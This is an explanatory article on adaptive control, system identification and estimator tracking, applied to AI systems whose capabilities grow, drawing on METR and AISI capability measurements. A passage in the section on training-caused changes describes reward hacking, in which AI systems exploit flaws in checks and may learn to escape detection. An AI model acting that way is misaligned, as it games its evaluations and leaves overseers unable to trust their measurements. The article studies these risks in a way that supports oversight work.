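# Adaptive control and system identification when the controlled system keeps gaining capabilities

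## What do adaptive control and system identification do?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer a system by choosing its inputs. Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a tumour under treatment or an AI system. Most control methods need a mathematical model of the plant. In system identification, an engineer records the plant's inputs and outputs and estimates the model that best accounts for them, called a fitted model. Adaptive control makes these estimates while the plant is running and adjusts the controller as they change. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field over seven decades and describes its aim as the real-time control of systems that the designer does not fully know.

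### A plant with two unknown numbers

Almost everything in the theory already appears in the simplest plant that anyone would want to control:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

The state x(t) describes the plant's condition at time step t, such as the angle of an aircraft's nose above or below level. The input u(t) is what the controller chooses, such as the elevator deflection. The noise w(t) represents disturbances the controller doesn't cause, such as gusts. The parameter a determines how much of the current state carries over to the next step, and the gain b determines how strongly and in which direction the input changes the state. Without input or noise, a deviation grows by 20% per step if a = 1.2 and dies out if a is between −1 and 1.

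In feedback control, the input depends on the measured state. Under the rule u(t) = −k x(t), the plant and controller form a closed loop, and the state obeys x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + w(t). If a − bk lies strictly between −1 and 1 and the noise is bounded, the state stays bounded, so the controller stabilises the plant. Setting k = a/b makes a − bk zero, and only the latest noise remains in the state. When the noise is independent from step to step and inputs carry no penalty, no controller can hold the state closer to zero, so an engineer who knows a and b can compute the best controller.

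### Least squares and certainty equivalence

Suppose that the engineer has neither number. Each step yields one transition: a state, an input and the state that followed. A guess (â, b̂) turns the state and input into a prediction, â x(t) + b̂ u(t), and the prediction misses the next state by some error. Least squares picks the guess with the smallest sum of squared errors. Setting the derivatives of that sum to zero gives two linear equations, in which x⁺ stands for the next state and the sums run over all transitions so far:

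â Σx² + b̂ Σxu = Σxx⁺

â Σxu + b̂ Σu² = Σux⁺

A plant with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5 starts at x(0) = 1. The engineer first leaves the input at zero, and the state moves to 1.3, of which a gust contributed 0.1. This transition gives â = 1.3 but no information about b. The engineer then sets u(1) = −1, and the state moves to 1.04. With two transitions and two unknowns, the estimates fit the data exactly, so 1.04 = 1.3 × 1.3 − b̂ and b̂ = 0.65.

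Certainty equivalence now turns the estimates into a control law. The slogan in the lecture slides of Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, who credit the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, is "Design as if the estimates were correct". The best controller for the true plant has k = a/b, so the adaptive controller applies u(t) = −(â/b̂) x(t). Here the ratio is 2 and the input is −2.08. Had the estimates been right, the state would have landed at zero, give or take the noise. It lands at 0.2, and this transition goes into the sums:

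3.77 â − 3.46 b̂ = 2.86

−3.46 â + 5.33 b̂ = −1.46

Solving with the unrounded sums gives â = 1.259 and b̂ = 0.545, both closer to the true values. One more round gives the last line of the table.

| t | x(t) | u(t) | w(t) | x(t+1) | â afterwards | b̂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.300 | 1.300 | none yet |
| 1 | 1.300 | −1.000 | −0.020 | 1.040 | 1.300 | 0.650 |
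| 2 | 1.040 | −2.080 | −0.008 | 0.200 | 1.259 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.200 | −0.462 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 1.255 | 0.538 |

After four transitions the ratio â/b̂ is 2.33, against an ideal of 2.4, and the closed-loop factor is about 0.03. The control is nearly perfect even though â is 5% too high and b̂ 8% too high, because the two errors largely cancel in the ratio. The last transition barely changed the estimates because the state and input had both become small, so it provided little information about the parameters. For the estimates to reach the true values in general, the inputs must keep varying enough to determine every parameter, a condition called persistent excitation.

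In practice, a controller updates its old estimate at each step instead of solving the equations again. Recursive least squares does this by adding a correction proportional to the latest prediction error, with a gain that shrinks as data accumulate. This averaging is sensible for a fixed plant, but if the plant changes after thousands of steps, the estimate responds slowly because the old data outweigh the new.

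The size of the correction also matters at the start. Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, considers the scalar plant with a = 2 and b = 1 and a controller that begins with the guesses â = 1 and b̂ = 2. The gain k is then 0.5 and the closed-loop factor 1.5, so the state grows by half at each step until the estimates improve. The usual update rule divides the correction by the squared size of the signals plus a constant, which prevents division by something close to zero. If the state starts very small, the constant is much larger than the squared signals, so the corrections are tiny and the state keeps growing by at least a quarter per step. This growth can last arbitrarily long if the starting state is small enough. Miller drops the constant and confines the estimates to a bounded set that the designer chooses in advance. He proves that, with this version,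 the effect of the starting state dies out exponentially and the effect of noise stays in proportion to its size, without requiring persistent excitation.

Certainty equivalence does not account for how uncertain the estimates are. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2018) considers the case where a = 1 is known and only b is uncertain, with estimate b̂ and variance P. Minimising the expected square of the next state gives u = −b̂x/(b̂² + P), a smaller input than under certainty equivalence. The two laws coincide when P is zero. Neither law moves the plant in order to learn about it. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum added that step in 1960 with dual control.

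### Self-tuning, model-reference and robust control

The controller in the worked example is a small self-tuning regulator. Its inner feedback loop computes the input from the state, while an outer loop estimates the plant and redesigns the feedback. The design came from process control, where Åström and Björn Wittenmark published it in 1973. In an early trial, researchers in Lund supervised the control of an ore crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 km away, over a telephone line. According to Åström, the crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kW, although nobody had modelled its physics.

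A self-tuner can succeed even with a wrong fitted model. Bernhardsson and Åström take a plant with a = 0.9 and b = 3 whose noise is correlated from one step to the next, and give the controller a fitted model that fixes b at 1 and treats the noise as uncorrelated, leaving only â to be estimated. Substituting the control law u = −âx into the least-squares equation shows that, if the estimate settles and the state stays bounded on average, successive states must become uncorrelated. For this plant that happens only when the gain â is 0.2, which is also the gain of the best controller, so the control is optimal even though â is far from the true value of 0.9. This works because one adjustable number is enough to express the best controller for this plant. It would not work for a plant that needed a controller with more terms.

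Model-reference adaptive control starts from the desired behaviour instead. The designer writes down a reference model, a simulated system with the ideal response (nobody fits it to data), gives it the same commands as the plant, and adjusts the controller until the plant follows the simulation. The derivation is shortest in continuous time, where the scalar plant without noise reads dx/dt = a x + b u and a positive a means instability. Let the reference model be dx_m/dt = −a_m x_m + b_m r, with r the command and a_m positive, and let the controller be u = θ₁r − θ₂x. If θ₁ = b_m/b and θ₂ = (a + a_m)/b, the plant behaves exactly like the reference model. The designer cannot compute these values without a and b, and so adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ by the tracking error e = x − x_m:

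dθ₁/dt = −γ r e,  dθ₂/dt = γ x e

where γ > 0 sets the speed. The proof that this works uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that cannot be negative and that never rises, much like the energy of a damped pendulum:

V = ½ [e² + (bθ₁ − b_m)²/(bγ) + (bθ₂ − a − a_m)²/(bγ)]

In the derivative of V, every term that contains an unknown parameter cancels, leaving dV/dt = −a_m e². So for bounded commands, the error goes to zero and the controller's parameters stay bounded, though they need not reach their ideal values.

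That formula relies on two assumptions. V is non-negative only if b is positive, so the designer must know the sign of b (for a negative b, the signs in the two rules flip). The cancellation also requires a to be constant. If a changes, dV/dt gains the term −(bθ₂ − a − a_m)(da/dt)/(bγ), which the designer cannot cancel because both a and its rate of change are unknown.

In robust control, the designer picks one fixed controller that works across a range of plants, and the controller does not learn. In discrete time with b = 0.5, the fixed gain k = 2.4 stabilises every plant with a between 0.2 and 2.2. A different gain shifts this window but does not change its width of 2. Inside the window, stability is guaranteed from the first step and does not depend on data. At a = 2.3 the state diverges, and the controller does not adjust. An adaptive controller has no such fixed limit, but its guarantee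 depends on how the estimator behaves. Gain scheduling is an intermediate approach in which the controller switches among precomputed settings according to a measured quantity, such as airspeed.

### From flight control to reinforcement learning

Adaptive control began with aircraft in the 1950s. Fast aircraft flew in such varied conditions that one set of controller gains worked for only a small part of the range, so engineers looked for autopilots that would retune themselves in flight. The 1959 *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* included presentations from MIT and Honeywell. The "MIT rule" of that period moved each controller parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error against a reference model. Åström calls this the brave era and describes its approach as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" Theoretical analysis lagged behind practice.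 On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane crashed, and Hovakimyan, in *L1 adaptive control*, attributes the crash to an adaptive controller that was stable but not robust.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe what followed. Researchers found that the MIT rule can itself cause instability when a lag separates the error from the adjustment, and they rebuilt the adjustment rules around Lyapunov functions like the one above. General proofs came around 1980. Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, for example, proved that for discrete-time plants, inputs and outputs stay bounded and, without noise, the output converges to its target. But in 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that such controllers could fail on plants with dynamics that the fitted model left out. Researchers spent much of the next two decades on repairs, such as switching off adaptation when errors are small or keeping the estimates inside a bounded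 set.

Researchers connected reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour from a numerical reward or cost, to adaptive control around 1990. A 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues is titled *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*. Reinforcement learning aims for the lowest total cost and usually trains at length beforehand, whereas classical adaptive control aims first to keep behaviour bounded from a cold start. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, combines the two by training off-line and then planning on-line, as the chess program AlphaZero does, and argues that replanning at every step gives resilience when the plant's parameters change. Annaswamy and Fradkov are more guarded about neural controllers. They expect sudden bursts of large error if the plant's parameters shift without warning after a network has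 trained on one set of them, and they list guarantees for that case as an open problem.

### What the stability proofs assume

The 1980 theorem assumes that the designer knows the plant's delay, the sign of its gain and an upper limit on its order (roughly, the number of past values that the next output depends on). It also requires the plant to be "minimum phase", meaning that forcing the output onto its target does not make anything inside the plant grow without bound. The scalar plant meets this condition automatically. The classical proofs in general also assume that the parameters stay constant or change slowly and that the disturbances stay bounded. A plant that gains capabilities, meaning things it can do when its inputs call for them, does not violate all of these assumptions at once.

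When a system gains capabilities, the first assumption to fail is that its parameters are constant. Growth can raise a without changing the form of the scalar plant, and existing theory can handle this if the growth is slow. Miller, for example, proves that his controller tolerates some variation. But his proof requires the parameters to stay inside a set that the designer chose beforehand. Suppose that the set allows a and b to lie between 1 and 2, and that b is in fact 1. The largest gain that any permitted estimate can produce is 2, so once a passes 3 the state diverges however good the data are. An older distinction, from *Adaptive Control Theory* in the Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control, applies here. A controller is "potentially adaptive" if it can adjust to any one of a set of tasks, and "compatibly adaptive" if it keeps that ability whatever sequence of tasks it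 has already met. A proof for an unknown but constant plant establishes only the first, weaker property. Recursive least squares can have that property and lose the second, because its corrections shrink over time.

If the designer has the sign of the gain b wrong, the controller can amplify the deviation it should cancel. For example, with a = 1.2 and k = 2.4, if b is −0.5 instead of the assumed +0.5, the deviation's growth factor doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. No fixed k works for both signs when a is 1 or more. Since Nussbaum's 1983 result, theorists have worked on removing the assumption that the sign is known. *Exponentially stable adaptive control. Part I. Time-invariant plants* (Glushchenko, Lastochkin and Petrov, 2022) proposes an adjustment law that needs neither the sign nor the size of the gain, but only for plants that do not change. With many inputs the gain is a matrix and there are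 far more than two cases. *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* describes one kind of universal controller for this setting as extremely complicated, if it is possible at all. Growth in a plant's capabilities does not always reverse the sign, but it can, for instance when the plant acquires a way of counteracting an input that used to work.

The most serious failure is in the assumption about structure and order. If the plant acquires an unmeasured second internal state z(t) that feeds into x(t+1), no values of â and b̂ can reproduce the new behaviour, so more data will not help. Engineers call such behaviour unmodelled dynamics. The assumption of bounded disturbances then fails too, because w(t) includes whatever the fitted model cannot express. If z grows along with x, this "noise" grows with the state that the controller is meant to keep small.

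## How can a plant gain capabilities, and how do AI systems gain them?

A plant that gains capabilities can break the assumptions of the stability proofs in four ways. Its parameters can drift, they can jump, the plant can acquire parts that the fitted model lacks, and the control itself can change the plant. All four can be written in the notation of the scalar plant, and each has a counterpart in AI systems.

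### Four kinds of change in the scalar plant

Under drift, a parameter moves a little at every step:

a(t+1) = a(t) + d(t), where d(t) never exceeds some small size δ

In the earlier example, a = 1.2, b = 0.5 and k = 2.4. If a rises by 0.01 per step while k stays fixed, the closed-loop factor climbs from 0 to 0.1 after ten steps and to 1 after a hundred. The feedback shrinks deviations until the factor reaches 1, so an adaptive controller has about a hundred steps to correct its estimate.

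Under a jump, the parameter changes all at once:

a(t) = a₀ before step T, and a(t) = a₁ from step T on

If a goes from 1.2 to 2.5, the closed-loop factor goes from 0 to 1.3, and the state then grows by 30% per step. The least-squares estimate is still close to 1.2 when a changes.

A new part can be a state, such as the unmeasured z that feeds into x:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + c z(t) + w(t)

z(t+1) = f z(t) + g x(t)

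Suppose a and b keep their values and c = 1, f = 0.9 and g = 0.2. With k = 2.4, the state now grows by about 8% per step, even though the controller's values for a and b are exactly right. No other constant k works either, because stability would require a − bk to be both below −1 and above −0.89. The new part can also be an input. If someone other than the controller gains an input v(t), the first equation gains a term b₂v(t).

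The control itself changes the plant when a parameter depends on past inputs:

a(t+1) = a(t) + q u(t)², with q > 0

Each correction now makes the plant harder to control. A deviation ten times as large needs an input ten times as large, which increases the parameter *a* by a hundred times as much. A tumour behaves somewhat like this when a drug kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones.

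For an AI system, u stands for what developers and operators do, such as training updates, instructions and limits on access, and x for a measured departure from the behaviour they want. Capability acts through a, b and any new parts, since it affects how large a departure becomes if nobody corrects it and how much a given correction achieves.

### Gradual gains in training

Coding agents are AI systems that work through a programming task over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research tasks these agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may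 have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. According to the same article, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

A fixed set of tasks avoids the problem of a changing mix. The best-known measurement of this sort comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes people a time t:

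log[p/(1 − p)] = β (log h − log t)

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, and an AI system usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person does.

How fast h grows depends on the starting date and on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The trend became steeper because, on the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

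The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error common to all tasks multiplies every horizon by the same number, which shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. A bias that differs between short and long tasks could change the slope, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

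The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to cyber attacks, with 80% success as its standard. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, down from a November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Dropping any one AI system from the data keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, as one would expect if the gains had accumulated over many releases. Two newer systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend, and AISI leaves open whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

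| Measurement | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% success, old tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, 50% success, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR, 50% success, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, 50% success, old tasks | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, 50% success, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
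| AISI, cyber tasks, 80% success | estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, 80% success | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data at 80% success, as AISI computes it | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

At the slowest of METR's rates, a horizon of four hours would grow to about 15 hours in a year, and at the fastest to about 69 hours. The Epoch index implies a rate between these two. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The index rises 14 points a year, which by this rule means a doubling every 4.3 months.

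METR labels horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. The fitted curve needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point, some that the AI system mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. In its February progress report, METR (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original series took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR has human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. Once an AI system solves nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond almost all of the tasks, and a few successes or failures move it a long way. Estimates become imprecise well before 16 hours: the January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. AISI's tasks are also close to the limit of what they can measure, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt.

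*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but AI systems do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

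From company data, Naam estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating the Epoch index onto METR's scale gives times 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. He also finds that this task length grew far more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This finding matters more for control because it concerns the size of d(t), but the changing mix of tasks weakens it. If researchers give harder work to better agents, measured success rises more slowly than capability does.

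### Abrupt gains on particular tasks

Steady improvement can look like a jump when the score is all or nothing. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Suppose an AI system completes each step with the same probability, independently of the others. At 90% per step it finishes the whole attack 3% of the time, at 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed.

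The unit of measurement can exaggerate a gain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of that relation from the data, which improved predictions on tasks held back from the fit. They found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 3-minute tasks. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a horizon tenfold across that range, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially overall.

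Some gains on single tasks seem abrupt. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. An aggregate curve can rise smoothly while individual tasks go from never being solved to always being solved between releases. AISI observed a similar change without a new release, when a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development) solved a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No AI system had solved it before.

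METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude systems. According to Infobae's summary, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR widens the range to between 1.3 and 3 times to allow for other uncertainties.

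Whether the line jumped or became steeper depends on which AI systems are plotted. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public systems alone fit a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that the unreleased systems rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, re-plotted the index and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data well. In the scalar plant, this corresponds to a jump in the parameter a followed by a larger d(t). A controller has to re-estimate once after a jump, but under faster drift it has to re-estimate more often for as long as the drift lasts.

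### Gains after release

An AI system can gain capabilities after release without further training if operators give it new tools, more computation or better scaffolding, which is the software that passes it tools and manages its steps. METR measured the effect of scaffolding when it replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect and ran five AI systems on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. Both systems scored significantly higher under Vivaria across tasks, while the other three showed no significant difference. METR attributes the gap to the scaffold, which includes the prompts. The effect is small compared with the noise in the horizons, and it nearly vanished when METR repeated the comparison on the enlarged suite, but neither scaffold was meant to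 get the best performance from the systems.

The token budget matters more in AISI's tests. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that an AI system reads and writes) so that results stay comparable over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt without the cap. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks and expects success to keep rising beyond that, especially for the newest systems.

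In the scalar plant, the budget is the extra input v(t). If every test uses the same budget, v never varies, and no amount of test data can determine b₂. The developer then learns the size of b₂ only when a user sets a larger budget. Persistent memory, in which an AI system stores notes in one session and reads them in a later one, is more like the hidden state z, because the system's behaviour then depends on its own earlier actions. METR's runs are independent, so its horizons leave out whatever such a memory would add.

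### Changes that the training itself causes

Developers correct AI systems mainly by training them, which also changes what the systems can do. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, as Newsroom America notes. But an AI system can also earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check, which researchers call reward hacking. METR revised or dropped some of its tasks because they were easy to hack, and it screens runs for hacks before publishing a time horizon.

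Training against reward hacking does not remove the difficulty. Developers can penalize only the hacks they detect, so an AI system that stops hacking earns the same reward as one whose hacks escape detection. The training can therefore change the plant and make the measurement of x unreliable at the same time. Developers cannot tell from a drop in detected hacks alone whether the system is hacking less or escaping detection more often.

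A slower loop runs through the development process, because developers now use their AI systems to help build and supervise the next ones. Inside OpenAI, agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves AI systems to users. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic comes from the company's use of its own AI systems. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out the main alternatives because growth in computing power did not account for the speed-up, and new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted.

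The 80% is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, much of the drift in the latest AI systems depends on how capable the previous ones were and how heavily their developers relied on them. Imas and Garicano's finding would mean that it depends more on the budget, which a developer can observe and limit directly.

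### Capability has no agreed equation

All of these matches are loose, because a control engineer would want capability to be a state variable, a quantity whose present value, together with the inputs still to come, determines what happens next. A time horizon or an index score is only a summary of benchmark results. Two AI systems with the same horizon can differ widely on a given kind of work, as the spread from 25% to 79% inside OpenAI suggests. Nor does today's horizon determine tomorrow's without an equation for its growth, and researchers disagree about that equation. Three candidates, written for the horizon h, are:

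dh/dt = r h (exponential growth)

dh/dt = r h (1 − h/γ) (a sigmoid, which levels off at γ)

dh/dt = r(h) h, with r rising as h rises (feedback)

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue for the sigmoid. They fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading AI systems and found that growth had passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error of their curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the sigmoid by construction, because they chose the curve that minimises this error in raw minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of h. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The leading systems released closest to that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling should be around 200 minutes. Growth has gone past that ceiling. METR had already put Claude Opus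 4.5 at 289 minutes in December 2025, though with a wide interval, and by Naam's reading Mythos Preview reached four hours at the stricter standard of 80% success.

Their more general idea still stands. They treat the horizon as a product of two sigmoids, one for the basic AI system and one for its trained ability to reason step by step, and prove that such a product keeps growing until the last component has passed its turning point. On this account, exponential growth continues only while new techniques keep arriving, and the equation does not predict when the next one will arrive.

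Early data cannot show whether growth is exponential or sigmoid. At a tenth of its ceiling, a sigmoid still grows at 90% of the exponential rate, so small measurement errors lead to very different estimates of γ. METR makes the same point in defence of its exponential, and Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone don't rule out either curve.

There is least agreement about the feedback equation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: a higher index score yields more research labour, more labour yields more total research effort, and more effort yields a higher score. The Anthropic findings persuaded him that the link from score to labour is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only a little about the link from labour to effort, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken it later. Such a shortage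 would hold r(h) roughly constant, so growth would stay exponential. Without it, each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the one before, and any fixed timetable for re-estimating the plant would eventually be too slow.

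## How well can an estimator follow a plant that drifts or jumps?

Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters*, call recursive least squares unsuitable for continuously changing parameters because it cannot forget old data. The usual remedy is to give older data less weight, which lets the estimate keep changing but prevents it from ever becoming exact.

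### Forgetting old data

Let θ(t) be the parameter to follow, and suppose that each step yields a noisy measurement of it, y(t) = θ(t) + v(t). In the scalar plant, an engineer who knows b gets such a measurement of a from every transition, because (x(t+1) − b u(t))/x(t) equals a(t) + w(t)/x(t). An estimator with forgetting puts weight 1 − m on its previous estimate and weight m on the new measurement:

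θ̂(t) = (1 − m) θ̂(t−1) + m y(t)

A measurement that is k steps old then has weight m(1 − m)ᵏ. Engineers call 1 − m the forgetting factor. The textbook *Adaptive Control: Algorithms, Analysis and Applications* (2024) gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values, which correspond to a memory of roughly 20 to 100 steps.

The standard test case is a parameter that takes a random walk. *Low-Complexity Variable Forgetting Factor Techniques for RLS Algorithms in Interference Rejection Applications* (2013), for example, uses it to analyse filters for changing communication channels. At each step the parameter moves by a random amount d(t) with mean zero and variance q, while the measurement noise has variance r. Subtracting θ(t) from both sides of the update gives the error e(t) = θ̂(t) − θ(t):

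e(t) = (1 − m)[e(t−1) − d(t)] + m v(t)

The old error, the new movement and the new noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the error variance P has settled, it is the same before and after the update:

P = (1 − m)²(P + q) + m² r

Solving for P gives [(1 − m)² q + m² r]/[m(2 − m)], which for small m is close to

P ≈ q/(2m) + m r/2

The term q/(2m) is the error variance from relying on old measurements for too long, and m r/2 is the error variance from giving single measurements too much weight. Their sum is smallest when m = √(q/r), where the two terms are equal and P is about √(qr). With r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best m is 0.01 and the error variance is about 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. With q = 0.01, the best m is 0.1 and the error variance is about 0.1, or a typical error of 0.3. The table gives the error variance from the exact formula for both values of m.

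| Weight on new data | Slow plant (q = 0.0001) | Fast plant (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| m = 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.095 |

Setting m ten times too high or too low makes the variance about five times as large as it needs to be. An error of a factor of two adds only 25%, so a rough estimate of q is good enough. But when a plant gains capabilities, q itself can rise, and an m that suited last year's plant then becomes far too small.

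Even an optimal estimator faces this trade-off. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, recalculates the weight at every step as (P + q)/(P + q + r), where P is the variance of the current error. The weight starts high and, for a random walk, settles close to √(q/r), at 0.00995 for the slow plant and 0.095 for the fast one. When the movements and the noise are normally distributed, no estimator that uses only the measurements so far has a smaller mean squared error, so √(qr) is approximately the lowest mean squared error any such method can reach.

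Halving the typical error takes four times as many measurements if the parameter is constant. If the parameter moves, the typical error levels off at the fourth root of qr, so halving it takes sixteen times as many measurements per step.

When a plant has several parameters, each may need its own m. *A New Recursive Least-Squares Method with Multiple Forgetting Schemes* (2015) gives different forgetting factors to parameters that hardly change and parameters that change quickly. An estimator for an AI system probably needs this, because AI systems improve at different rates on different kinds of work.

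### Lag behind steady growth

A random walk is as likely to go down as up, so the estimate is right on average. Growth in one direction adds a systematic error. Suppose that θ grows by a fraction ρ at every step. Without noise, the estimate is the weighted sum of past values:

θ̂(t) = m θ(t) [1 + (1 − m)/(1 + ρ) + ((1 − m)/(1 + ρ))² + …] = θ(t) · m(1 + ρ)/(m + ρ)

With ρ = 0.05 and m = 0.1, the fraction is 0.105/0.15 = 0.7, so the estimate settles 30% below the true value however long the estimator runs. Growth of 5% a step doubles the parameter in about 14 steps. If a step is a week, the doubling time is about 100 days, close to METR's estimates of the doubling time for AI systems' time horizons since 2024.

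Raising m to 0.5 cuts the shortfall to 4.5%, but noise then contributes a variance of 0.33 r, compared with 0.05 r at m = 0.1.

This shortfall can destabilize the control loop. When the controller acts at time t, its newest measurement describes a(t−1), so with ρ = 0.05 and m = 0.1 its estimate is a third too low. Under certainty equivalence the closed-loop factor a − â is then a/3, which reaches 1 when a reaches 3. Starting from a = 1.2, this takes 19 steps, six more than the fixed gain k = 2.4 would have lasted. Steady linear drift is much easier to follow. If a rises by 0.01 per step, the estimate trails by 0.01/m = 0.1 when the controller acts, so the closed-loop factor stays at a harmless 0.1, whereas under the fixed gain it keeps climbing.

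An estimator can remove the lag by also estimating the trend. It keeps a slope ŝ, predicts the next value as p(t) = θ̂(t−1) + ŝ(t−1), and corrects both numbers by the prediction error:

θ̂(t) = p(t) + m[y(t) − p(t)]

ŝ(t) = ŝ(t−1) + n[y(t) − p(t)]

If θ rises by the same amount at every step, the predictions become exact and the lag disappears. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the same estimator follows it without lag if it works on log θ. The estimator is also a Kalman filter for a model in which the slope takes a random walk. Estimating the slope adds noise. With m = 0.1 and n = 0.005, the noise variance is 0.075 r, up from 0.053 r without the slope.

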